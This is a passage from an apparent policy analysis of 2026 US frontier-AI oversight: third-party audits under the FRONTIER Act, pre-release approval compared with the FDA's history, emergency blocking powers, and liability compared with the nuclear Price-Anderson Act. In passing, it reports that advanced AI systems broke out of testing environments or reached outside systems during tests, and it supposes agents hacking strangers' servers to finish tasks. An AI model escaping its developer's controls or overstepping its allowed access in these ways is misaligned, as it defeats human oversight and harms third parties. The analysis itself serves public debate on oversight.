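A company has to reach both the revenue and the spending threshold, so a laboratory that spends billions on research and sells almost nothing would not be audited, however capable its models. The lower revenue threshold is otherwise strict, at $50 million over three years, compared with the $500 million in one year that triggers SB 53's full duties. Anthropic earned more than three times the upper threshold in a single quarter. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds later but not lower them, so it could not require audits of a small company whose models turned out to be dangerous.

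The company hires and pays the auditor for the yearly audit. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on what the auditor finds. The company must give the auditor access to its records, systems and staff, but it may forbid copying and require the auditor to read documents on the premises. The auditor reports whether the company "substantially complied" with its plan and lists any material deviations. Within 30 days, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

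The bill assigns the adequacy assessment to an "independent verification organization." A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these verifiers after judging their methods and their independence from the AI industry. The verifier also examines models the company uses only internally. It assesses whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, defined by the same casualty and damage thresholds as in SB 53. For example, a verifier might have to weigh hoped-for medical advances against a small chance of a biological attack. The bill leaves the method for weighing them to the verifiers and future regulations.

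If the verifier finds a serious weakness, the company can't hide the report from the government, because the Under Secretary receives it when the company does. The company has 14 days to describe how it will respond. The verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the response is enough, and the company sends that opinion to the Under Secretary. But no clause directly obliges the company to carry out the recommendations. The bill requires the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, so much of the audit's effect depends on regulations that don't exist yet. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must report it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model by emergency order.

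A company that refuses access or fails to file its response faces a fine of up to $1 million a day, about half a percent of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, which would worry a company that size much more than the fine.

### When an audit limits sales

As the bill stands, these audits are a fixed cost. If the verifier charged a hypothetical $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. For a developer that barely reaches the lower thresholds, a $5 million compliance audit would take about 30% of yearly revenue. But such a company relies on investors' money, and the audit would be only 1.5% of its development spending.

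The company doesn't have to wait for either audit before releasing a model. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticised the bill for leaving the release decision to developers, who have a strong incentive to release risky systems. But he credited it with giving the government a way to halt a model after release.

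One added sentence could turn this requirement into a rule that caps revenue. If a company could not release a model until the verifier had approved its response to a bad report, the 14-day and seven-day periods would delay the release by 21 days. Under the earlier assumption that a new model raises daily revenue by 10%, that delay would cost Anthropic about $380 million, more than seven times the hypothetical fee. A second round of corrections would add to the cost.

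A rule requiring evaluators to approve a model before its developer uses it internally might not delay any sale of the current model. But it would slow research and reduce the value of future models, because frontier developers use their newest models to help build the next ones. If developers replace a model every six months, a 30-day wait could lengthen each cycle by up to a sixth. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

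There is a strong safety case for giving outside evaluators early access to a company's internal work. Leicht, in *send them in*, argues that many of the worst risks come from internal decisions, such as how to set up a training run, and that the critical moment for a government to step in might arrive long before release. He wants a few people from an outside organisation to be permanently present in each company, reading logs and talking to executives. An evaluator who can only watch and report adds little to a company's costs, while one with a veto at that early stage would have the most influence over risk and cost the company the most.

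A shortage of auditors could also cause delay if the law made companies wait for one. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by starting the duty to hire a verifier one year after the Commerce Department licenses the first one with room for a client. Commerce has 180 days to write the licensing rules, so the duty would start about 18 months after enactment even if Commerce licensed a verifier the day the rules were ready. Until then, nobody would have to assess whether the plans were adequate. Carson expects the market for verifiers to take years to develop.

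An audit that cannot block a release might still reduce a company's sales, because the company has to publish the findings. A hospital that reads about an unresolved weakness may choose another supplier. But the company can redact trade secrets and security details, and the redacted report may not include enough detail to deter customers.

### Audits in Illinois and Washington

Illinois lawmakers kept the outside audits that California and New York had dropped. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reported in June that Governor JB Pritzker was expected to sign their bill, SB 315, soon. Virginia's law requires state officials to study whether independent verification organizations would work, but places no requirements on developers.

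Obernolte and Trahan released their first federal proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, on June 4. It already had licensed verifiers auditing large developers twice a year, but the audit rules would have expired after three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, and reported opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labour. This opposition is weak evidence of how people viewed the audits, since ARI attributes much of the anger to a clause that would have overridden state laws.

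When the sponsors turned the draft's frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act, they reserved the licensed verifiers for the largest developers, gave the next group a lighter yearly audit, and dropped the expiry date. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, gave a new reason for the bill in the press release from Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). She said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week, and that such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors".

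OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill on September 15. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, backed the audit requirement at a meeting with lawmakers in Washington. OpenAI had never before supported a federal mandate for outside assessment, and two years earlier it had objected to the outside evaluation in SB 1047.

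Two weeks later, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

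The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by December 31, a deadline they could meet by signing a contract. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, adds that they committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors may start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

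Anthropic has gone further by embedding evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. These evaluators can learn about a problem while Anthropic is still building the model, which a yearly auditor usually cannot. But Anthropic can still release a model they think is unsafe.

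### Why companies came to accept audits

The simplest explanation is that the audits proposed in 2026 don't delay releases. SB 1047 combined its yearly audit with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, so an auditor's criticism could have become evidence that a release was illegal. The accord has no such ban. The FRONTIER Act lets the government suspend a model, but only if a catastrophe is imminent, and Lehane endorsed only parts of the act. Anthropic's draft bill also combines outside evaluators with a narrow power to block models.

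Audits can also benefit the audited company financially. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Outside evaluators can see that material and publish their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal that draws on other industries, argues that good audits would make people more confident about investing in AI and using it in high-stakes sectors. A bank that had held off might then start buying AI products. Careful developers should gain most, since an honest audit would distinguish them from careless ones.

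Pressure after accidents surely helped as well. Mascellino links the accord's wording on hacking to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests. But these incidents cannot be the only cause, because the companies had begun to act before most of them became public. OpenAI published its own framework for federal regulation in June, and Anthropic followed eight days later with a plan for government testing modelled on aviation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's framework for giving far more detail on overriding state laws than on the organisations that would do the assessing. OpenAI may have accepted audits partly in exchange for a single national rule.

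The record fits the prediction that companies accept fixed costs and resist delays, but it doesn't prove it, since no American audit has yet been able to stop a release. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also asked for more than the prediction would suggest. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that includes audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development. A profit-seeking company could still support that package if it bound every serious rival.

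### When a company pays its own auditor

An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. The best test of how much this matters comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where certain polluting factories had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions. The state's pollution regulator certified the auditors, but each factory chose its own auditor and paid it directly.

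Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the regulator and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new audit system. Each factory in the new system got a randomly chosen auditor, who was paid a flat fee from a common fund. Independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of factories, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories kept the existing system.

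Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust from chimneys, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The false readings tended to sit just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. In response, factories in the new system cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the worst polluters made the largest reductions.

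Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. The incentives had distorted their reports, so better training alone would not have fixed the problem. But the experiment changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors together, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

The AI proposals adopt some of the Gujarat reforms and leave out others.

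| | Who picks the auditor | How the auditor gets paid | Who checks the auditor | Reward or penalty for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | By the factory | No routine check | Little |
| Gujarat, new system | Random draw | Flat fee from a common fund | Engineers repeat a random sample of readings | Higher pay for accurate readings in year two |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The developer | By the developer; the fee can't depend on the result | No routine check | None specified |
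| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | The developer, from licensed firms | Conflict-of-interest rules left to the Commerce Department | Commerce may order a repeat assessment | Loss of licence for missing a serious failure |

The FRONTIER Act bans fees that depend on an audit's result, but a developer that dislikes a report can still hire someone else for the next contract. The accord is no better, since the six companies hire their own auditors. Licensing alone might not help much either, because Gujarat's auditors were also certified. The threat of losing the licence could help. The Commerce Department must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had warned about the problem and the developer ignored it. That gives verifiers a good reason to write down their doubts. But catastrophes are rare, and a lenient verifier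 might work for years before a failure exposed it. The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which may persuade more firms to enter the market but removes another reason to be strict.

The power to order repeat assessments is the closest thing in the bill to Gujarat's second measurements. It would work better if the Under Secretary routinely ordered them for randomly chosen cases, because a verifier who expects no second visit has less reason to fear being caught.

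Congress could add the common fund at little cost. The bill already charges large developers a fee to fund a public register, and the Commerce Department could collect the verifiers' pay in the same way and assign verifiers to companies. Each developer would pay about the same but could no longer choose its verifier. Some would reasonably object to having to show trade secrets to a firm they had not picked.

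Independence is harder for auditors in AI than in Gujarat because they have fewer possible clients. If there are only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, a verifier that loses one loses a tenth or more of its possible clients. Anthropic wants evaluators that don't depend on it financially, and a firm that only audits frontier AI would struggle to meet that condition. A common fund would help, because no single developer could cut off the firm's income.

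Gujarat's engineers had another advantage because they could measure pollution directly with an instrument in a chimney. No comparable instrument measures whether an AI system will escape its developer's control, and OpenAI admitted in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Paying verifiers for accurate forecasts of catastrophe is therefore impractical. But Gujarat's method could be copied almost directly for narrower checks that a second team can repeat, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised or whether its safeguards block a set of dangerous requests.

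## Testing and approval before release

The audits that companies accepted in 2026 let developers decide when to release a model. Other proposals would make the company wait while officials test the model, or let officials block the release. These rules would shorten the already brief period in which a model can earn money.

### What a delay costs

In the earlier example, a new model adds 10%, or $18.5 million a day, to revenue like Anthropic's in the third quarter. If a better model replaces it 180 days after the planned release, releasing it on time brings in $3.33 billion of extra revenue. If the successor still arrives on schedule, each day of delay removes one of those 180 days.

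The model's lead over its rivals is probably largest at release and shrinks as competitors catch up, whereas the calculation above assumes that it stays the same until the last day. If the extra revenue starts at $37 million a day and falls in a straight line to zero on day 180, the total is the same, but a delay loses the days that earn the most. The share of revenue lost to a delay of d days is then 1 − (1 − d/180)².

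| Delay | One company waits, steady lead | One company waits, shrinking lead | Every rival waits equally long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $260 million (8%) | $500 million (15%) | $13 million |
| 30 days | $555 million (17%) | $1.0 billion (31%) | $27 million |
| 90 days | $1.7 billion (50%) | $2.5 billion (75%) | $82 million |

In the last column, rival models are delayed too, so the company still earns the $3.33 billion, but later, and loses only the interest on it, here 10% a year. A 90-day delay therefore costs a company that waits alone 20 to 30 times as much as a delay that binds everyone. The cost of an American rule that Chinese developers could ignore would fall somewhere in between. The figures exclude the savings from serving fewer customers. They also exclude market growth, which would make a shared delay more expensive than the table shows.

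### Why an unknown date can cost more than a long wait

Under a fixed waiting period of, for example, 30 days, a developer submits its model, waits, and may then release it. During the wait, the company can finish its documentation, sign up customers, and arrange to rent extra chips from day 31. With an open-ended review, it has no release date to plan around.

Suppose a review takes 10 days for four models in five and 110 days for the fifth. The average wait is still 30 days, and with a steady lead the average loss of sales is still $555 million. With a shrinking lead the average loss is slightly smaller, because the last days of a long delay would have brought in little revenue. Uncertainty adds a further cost because the company has to plan without knowing the release date. If the new model needs extra chips at $10 million a day, the company can rent them from day 11 and pay for 100 idle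 days one time in five, or rent them from day 111 and lose 100 days of sales four times in five. Renting early costs less, but it still costs $200 million on average. The true figure would be lower for a company short of chips, which could use some of the idle ones for other work.

A reviewer with no deadline can also ask for changes that no statute requires, and a company losing $18.5 million a day will probably agree.

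A power to block a release, by contrast, costs a company nothing until officials use it. A 2% chance that they would keep the model off the market for its whole sales life would mean an expected loss of $67 million, about a quarter of the cost of a guaranteed 14-day wait. The costs would be equal if the chance were almost 8%. A company may therefore prefer a narrow blocking power to a short wait for every model, even though the blocking power sounds much harsher.

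### How drug companies came to pay for faster reviews

The United States has tried several of these designs in regulating drugs. Under a 1938 law, a company applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug and could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who reviewed the sedative thalidomide in 1960 and 1961, kept it off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. In Europe and elsewhere, thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

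In 1962, Congress reversed the default with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to get the FDA's explicit approval and to prove that a drug worked as well as that it was safe. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) counted about 41 new drugs a year before the change and about 16 after it, and attributed most of the fall to the law. His critics pointed out that the number had been falling since the late 1950s.

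The amendments gave the FDA 180 days to decide. By the late 1980s a typical review took more than two years, because the agency had too few reviewers and the law imposed no penalty for late reviews. Patients, especially people with AIDS, demanded faster decisions. Drug companies wanted them too, although a 1984 law already reduced their losses by extending a drug's patent by up to five years to make up for time spent in review. AI developers have no similar protection, because a model stops selling once competitors overtake it, and no agency can delay that.

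Drug companies had long opposed paying fees to the FDA because they feared Congress would cut the agency's budget by the same amount. They changed their minds when the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 required the fees to add to public funding. In return, the FDA committed to reviewing 90% of standard applications within 12 months by 1997, and 90% of applications for drugs that promised a major advance within six months. The fee for a full application began at $100,000, which a drug with annual sales of $1 billion brings in in under an hour.

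The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress (*Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities*, 2002). Some of this drop would have happened anyway, since review times had begun to fall before the law. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues accounted for the earlier trend in *Industry Funding of the FDA* (2005) and still found that the fees had sped up the decline.

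### Whether faster reviews made drugs less safe

The General Accounting Office also found that safety concerns had led companies to withdraw 3.1% of the drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and 3.5% of those approved from 1993 to 2000. That difference is too small to show much, since a few withdrawals more or less would erase it. Berndt and colleagues found no significant rise in withdrawals either.

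*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that FDA approvals piled up in the last two months before the review deadline. Drugs approved in those months had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's strongest warning label, compared with drugs approved at other times. Few drugs were withdrawn, so the plausible range for the first figure ran from 1.3 to about 28. FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the pattern was not statistically significant in the agency's own records. Carpenter's group stood by its conclusion and repeated it in a larger study in 2012.

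Even if that finding holds, it doesn't show that patients were worse off. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that the withdrawn drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000. The estimate of harm counts only drugs that companies withdrew, so it misses side effects from drugs that stayed on the market. The dispute is partly about whether a reviewer facing a deadline skips the last and hardest questions, and counting withdrawals can't settle that.

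The balance could be quite different for AI. Delaying a drug leaves sick people untreated, while customers waiting for a delayed model can usually use the previous one for a few more weeks. A dangerous drug harms the people who take it, and the FDA can stop further sales, but a model that helps someone build a weapon harms people who never used it. The public-benefit case for faster review is therefore weaker in AI than it was in medicine.

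### What fees would do to an AI regulator

The drug companies' bargain suggests that AI developers would pay a great deal for a quick and predictable review. A developer that loses $18.5 million for each day of review would gain from paying a $100 million fee that shortened the review by six days. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that the first Obernolte-Trahan draft would have authorised the same amount each year for the government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

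Fees speed up reviews by paying for staff, and taxes can do the same. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) found that review times depended on how many staff the FDA had, not on whether fees or taxes paid for them. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, says an agency can't build staff expertise in days or even months, which is an argument for funding the staff before a law requires approvals.

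The FDA collects its application fee whether it approves or refuses a drug, so a single company can't buy approval. The industry gains influence more slowly, because fees now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's drug programme and the law authorising them expires every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates its review targets with the industry. For the first ten years, the FDA could spend the fees only on reviewing applications, not on monitoring drugs already on sale, so they expanded the work companies wanted and left Congress to fund the rest.

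An AI regulator would face the same pressure from far fewer companies, perhaps five to ten, and might get a fifth of its income from one of them. Still, funding the regulator through a compulsory fee is safer than letting each developer hire its own auditor, because a developer can't dismiss the regulator. Congress could reduce the risk by fixing the fee in law for many years and by letting the agency also spend it on monitoring after release.

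### The voluntary review of 2026

OpenAI advocated licensing AI models in 2023, according to CSIS, and Sen. Blumenthal's office published a framework that year proposing an independent body to license developers. Congress passed neither that framework nor a bill that Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in 2025. The bill would have required developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

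Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 revived the idea of testing and approval before release. Bullock writes that senior officials considered a mandatory licence like the FDA's. President Trump's executive order of June 2 instead called for a voluntary programme in which the National Security Agency would test new models for their ability to attack computer systems. The order expressly ruled out using the programme to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days later the Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public.

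OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready two weeks later. On June 26 it released the model to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government, and said officials had asked for the limited launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government towards a general release. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved the broad launch. A 12-day wait would cost a company of Anthropic's third-quarter size at most about $220 million if its lead held steady, and less if the early partners paid.

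Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events amount to a licensing requirement in practice. The administration sets the standard, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public gets it. Companies comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic. In August the administration completed the framework for the review and declined to publish it. The centre, a liberal think tank that strongly opposes Trump, warns that a president could use the system to favour one party's campaign or a company in which his family had invested, though it presents both cases as hypothetical. It also accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate.

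The strongest reason to doubt the argument is that nobody has shown the government punished Anthropic for refusing a review. Bullock attributes the export order to a vulnerability in Fable and says whether the order was wise depends on how serious the vulnerability was. Even so, a company that knows the government can remove its model without warning or a hearing has reason to comply with an official request. OpenAI behaved as if it needed permission, so the review, though legally voluntary, worked much like a clearance for that release.

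It still works that way, as far as outsiders can tell. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes mandatory approval before release as the formal version of the administration's current approach. A company shows officials its plans and the model's capabilities, and may have to limit the release to selected partners at first, until the government is satisfied. Because the rules are secret, a developer can't know how long this will take. In the terms of the drug case, the reviewer has no deadline, and courts have no published standard for judging a refusal.

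### Approval under the MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime because developers would need approval before releasing advanced models. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system and rely on independent verification organisations, which are licensed outside evaluators like those in the FRONTIER Act. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas.

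Requiring approval before release comes closest to the drug law of 1962. The company has to satisfy the regulator before releasing a model, so doubt about the model's safety keeps it off the market. That is the main safety advantage of this approach. Developers still can't confidently measure some important abilities, such as long-range autonomy, and under an approval rule these gaps in the evidence count against release. The gaps could also delay any harmless model. Without a reliable test, an honest regulator might approve nothing, or might approve nearly everything to avoid stopping the industry.

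The Schiff approach is stricter on paper than the present review, but it could cost companies less if it gave them a legal right to a decision by a deadline. The deadline would have to be enforceable, unlike the 180-day limit that the FDA ignored, and the regulator would need enough staff to meet it. Congress would also have to decide what happens when the regulator is late. If the model could then go on sale, as drugs could under the 1938 law, an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through.

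OpenAI's June proposal resembles that older rule. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the company would accept mandatory evaluation before release, but the government could not block a model, and the developer could release it once the deadline passed. Developers would face a known waiting period instead of an open-ended review, while the public would get information about the risk but no means of acting on it.

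### Emergency powers to block a model

An emergency power lets a company release its model by default and puts the burden on the government to stop it. The most detailed one is in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, as described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, sale or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days, and the company would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington.

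The two orders would last 135 days if run one after the other, or three-quarters of the 180-day sales life in the example. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation, less than the $18.5 million a day that a new model might bring in. The criminal penalties for wilful violations would probably frighten executives more than the fine.

The section would protect developers as well as threaten them, because it would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. Commerce could hardly repeat the abrupt June order on those grounds, though it might cite others.

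The bill's weakness is the word "imminent". The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives defines an imminent risk as a "present or impending" one. Someone must first notice the danger and convince the Secretary that it is close, and outside verifiers would not have to assess the models until about 18 months after the law passed. Timing is an even harder problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An order issued after such a release can't recall the copies, so the government can stop the danger only by acting before the release.

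The SAFE AI Act would combine an emergency power with testing before release. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, published an outline in November with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They promise "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues, who rate it the strongest of the current bills, report that government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal as well as public use. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The emergency power would be available almost at once, but most other provisions would take 18 months to start. A developer that replaces its models every six months would release three generations before the standards applied.

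A separate bipartisan proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would allow smaller interventions. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes orders from the Secretary of Homeland Security that begin with slowing a model's answers or limiting its users and end with a full shutdown. An official who can order a partial restriction might act sooner, because a false alarm would cost the company much less.

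### The politics, and where the companies stand

Some members of both parties now support powers to block AI models. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, in October backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue". In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block an unsafe model and let the company appeal to a federal court. They had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Hashim and Irwin thought the deal was a long way off and that none of the pending bills would pass in 2026.

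Approval before release has narrower political support. The MONITOR Act has a Democratic sponsor. Of the three main bills, only SAFE AI has sponsors from both parties, and it relies instead on a power to intervene. Companies have reason to prefer such a power because of the lost sales in the table above, but a legislator might prefer it simply because it needs fewer officials.

OpenAI has taken the most positions. It favoured licensing in 2023, when it led the market and earned far less than it does now. In 2026 it proposed evaluation without a veto, then accepted the government's limited launch while complaining about it. In September it endorsed the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, but not the emergency orders.

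Anthropic accepts in principle a power to block AI models, but only those that threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has separately proposed a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successor.

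Google, Meta and SpaceX have no recorded position on the emergency orders in the FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills. All three signed the White House accord, which leaves release decisions with the companies. No developer had a recorded position on the MONITOR Act as of December 5, two days after it was introduced.

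## Liability and safeguards that cost more with every use

Run-time safeguards, the programs that screen requests and answers, cost a developer more as it sells more, and so does liability for harm. Under some conditions, these costs restrict sales as much as a formal cap would.

### When liability works like a limit on sales

The expected liability from one use is the probability that it causes harm multiplied by the damages the company would pay. This liability is easy to handle when harms are small and frequent. If one task in 100,000 destroys somebody's files and the average claim is $2,000, the expected liability is two cents a task. The company can add that to its price, and an insurer with a year of claims data can quote a premium.

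If a model had a one in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion, the expected cost would be $1 billion a year, about 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Nobody knows the real probability, though, and the expected cost would be 0.15% of revenue at one in 10,000 and 15% at one in 100. An insurer that charged $1 billion a year would be promising to cover a loss a thousand times as large, with no past claims to check the price against. If no insurer will sell the cover, the company has to carry the risk itself or stop selling to the customers who create it.

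A company also can't pay more than it has. If it is worth $250 billion, its shareholders can lose only a quarter of the $1 trillion, so their expected loss is $250 million a year instead of $1 billion. Liability gives such a company, which lawyers call judgment-proof, too little reason to be careful, although its board may still fear bankruptcy.

Whether liability discourages sales also depends on the legal standard. Under negligence, victims must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, so a careful company should owe nothing however much it sells. Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm its model causes even if it was careful. Each extra sale then adds to the damages it can expect to pay, which gives it a reason to sell less as well as to take more care.

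Developers probably bear little of this cost today. Their business contracts routinely disclaim liability and shift it to the companies that build on their models, according to a model product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026). Eastland (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that there are few precedents on who pays when an AI agent does damage, or on how careful a developer must be.

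### The nuclear bargain of 1957

The American nuclear industry faced a similar problem before it had built many reactors. A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge of nuclear power, estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Private insurers together offered $60 million of coverage per plant. Industry representatives told Congress that companies would have to leave the field unless it limited their liability. Unlimited liability might have kept the number of private reactors close to zero, even though no law capped it.

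Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September. Each operator of a large reactor had to buy the $60 million of private insurance, and the government promised to pay up to $500 million more. Liability for one accident was capped at the total, $560 million, which was 8% of the study's worst estimate for property damage alone. The cover extended to suppliers, so a company that made pumps did not have to insure itself against a meltdown. In 1966 Congress also required operators to give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident, so victims did not have to prove negligence.

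A 1975 amendment gradually replaced the government's money with the industry's. Each site now carries $500 million in private insurance, and after a large accident at any plant, every operator must pay up to about $166 million per reactor into a common fund. Together, these come to roughly $16 billion. That is far more than the roughly $71 million insurers paid after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but far less than the 13.5 trillion yen (then almost $120 billion) that the Japanese government estimated in 2016 for compensation and decontamination after Fukushima.

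Critics object that an operator has no financial reason to prevent damage above the cap. A federal judge accepted this argument in 1977 and found that the act tended to encourage irresponsibility about safety. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling a year later in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*, reasoning that the cap did not change the strict licensing of reactors and that a utility would suffer enormous losses in an accident. The Three Mile Island accident soon supported the point about losses, because cleaning up the reactor cost nearly $1 billion, many times what the public received.

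Neither answer applies well to AI. Developers have no comparable licensing system, apart from the informal federal review of 2026. A reactor accident destroys the operator's own plant, whereas a model that helped a stranger make a weapon would damage its developer's reputation but not its data centres. A cap on AI liability would therefore probably weaken safety incentives more than the nuclear cap did.

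*Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1990) estimated that the cap was worth about $22 million a year per reactor to the owners. Heyes and Liston-Heyes corrected the method in 1998 and got $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000 in 2008. The highest figure is more than 36 times the lowest, even after decades of experience with reactors. Estimates for frontier AI would be even less certain.

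### The liability rules proposed in 2026

The draft SAFE AI Act, which would also let officials limit how fast models' capabilities grow, has the most ambitious liability rule of any comprehensive federal bill. Hashim and colleagues describe it as making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a customer asks an agent to collect data and the agent breaks into a stranger's server to get it, the stranger could recover damages from the developer. A criminal who deliberately uses a model to attack someone is a harder case, because the user intended the result.

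The SAFE rule would mostly add a true per-use cost. Agents do millions of tasks, and their errors are fairly small and should rise in number with the tasks, so claims would build up the data that insurers need. The worst case is still open-ended, since an agent could also damage a power grid by accident. The bill would not give developers a single national limit on liability either. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, its sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, so a state could impose heavier liability.

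Other federal proposals divide the burden differently:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents liable for hacking, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported. The liability would be criminal as well as civil, and insurance generally can't cover criminal penalties.
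- Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, released a draft CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
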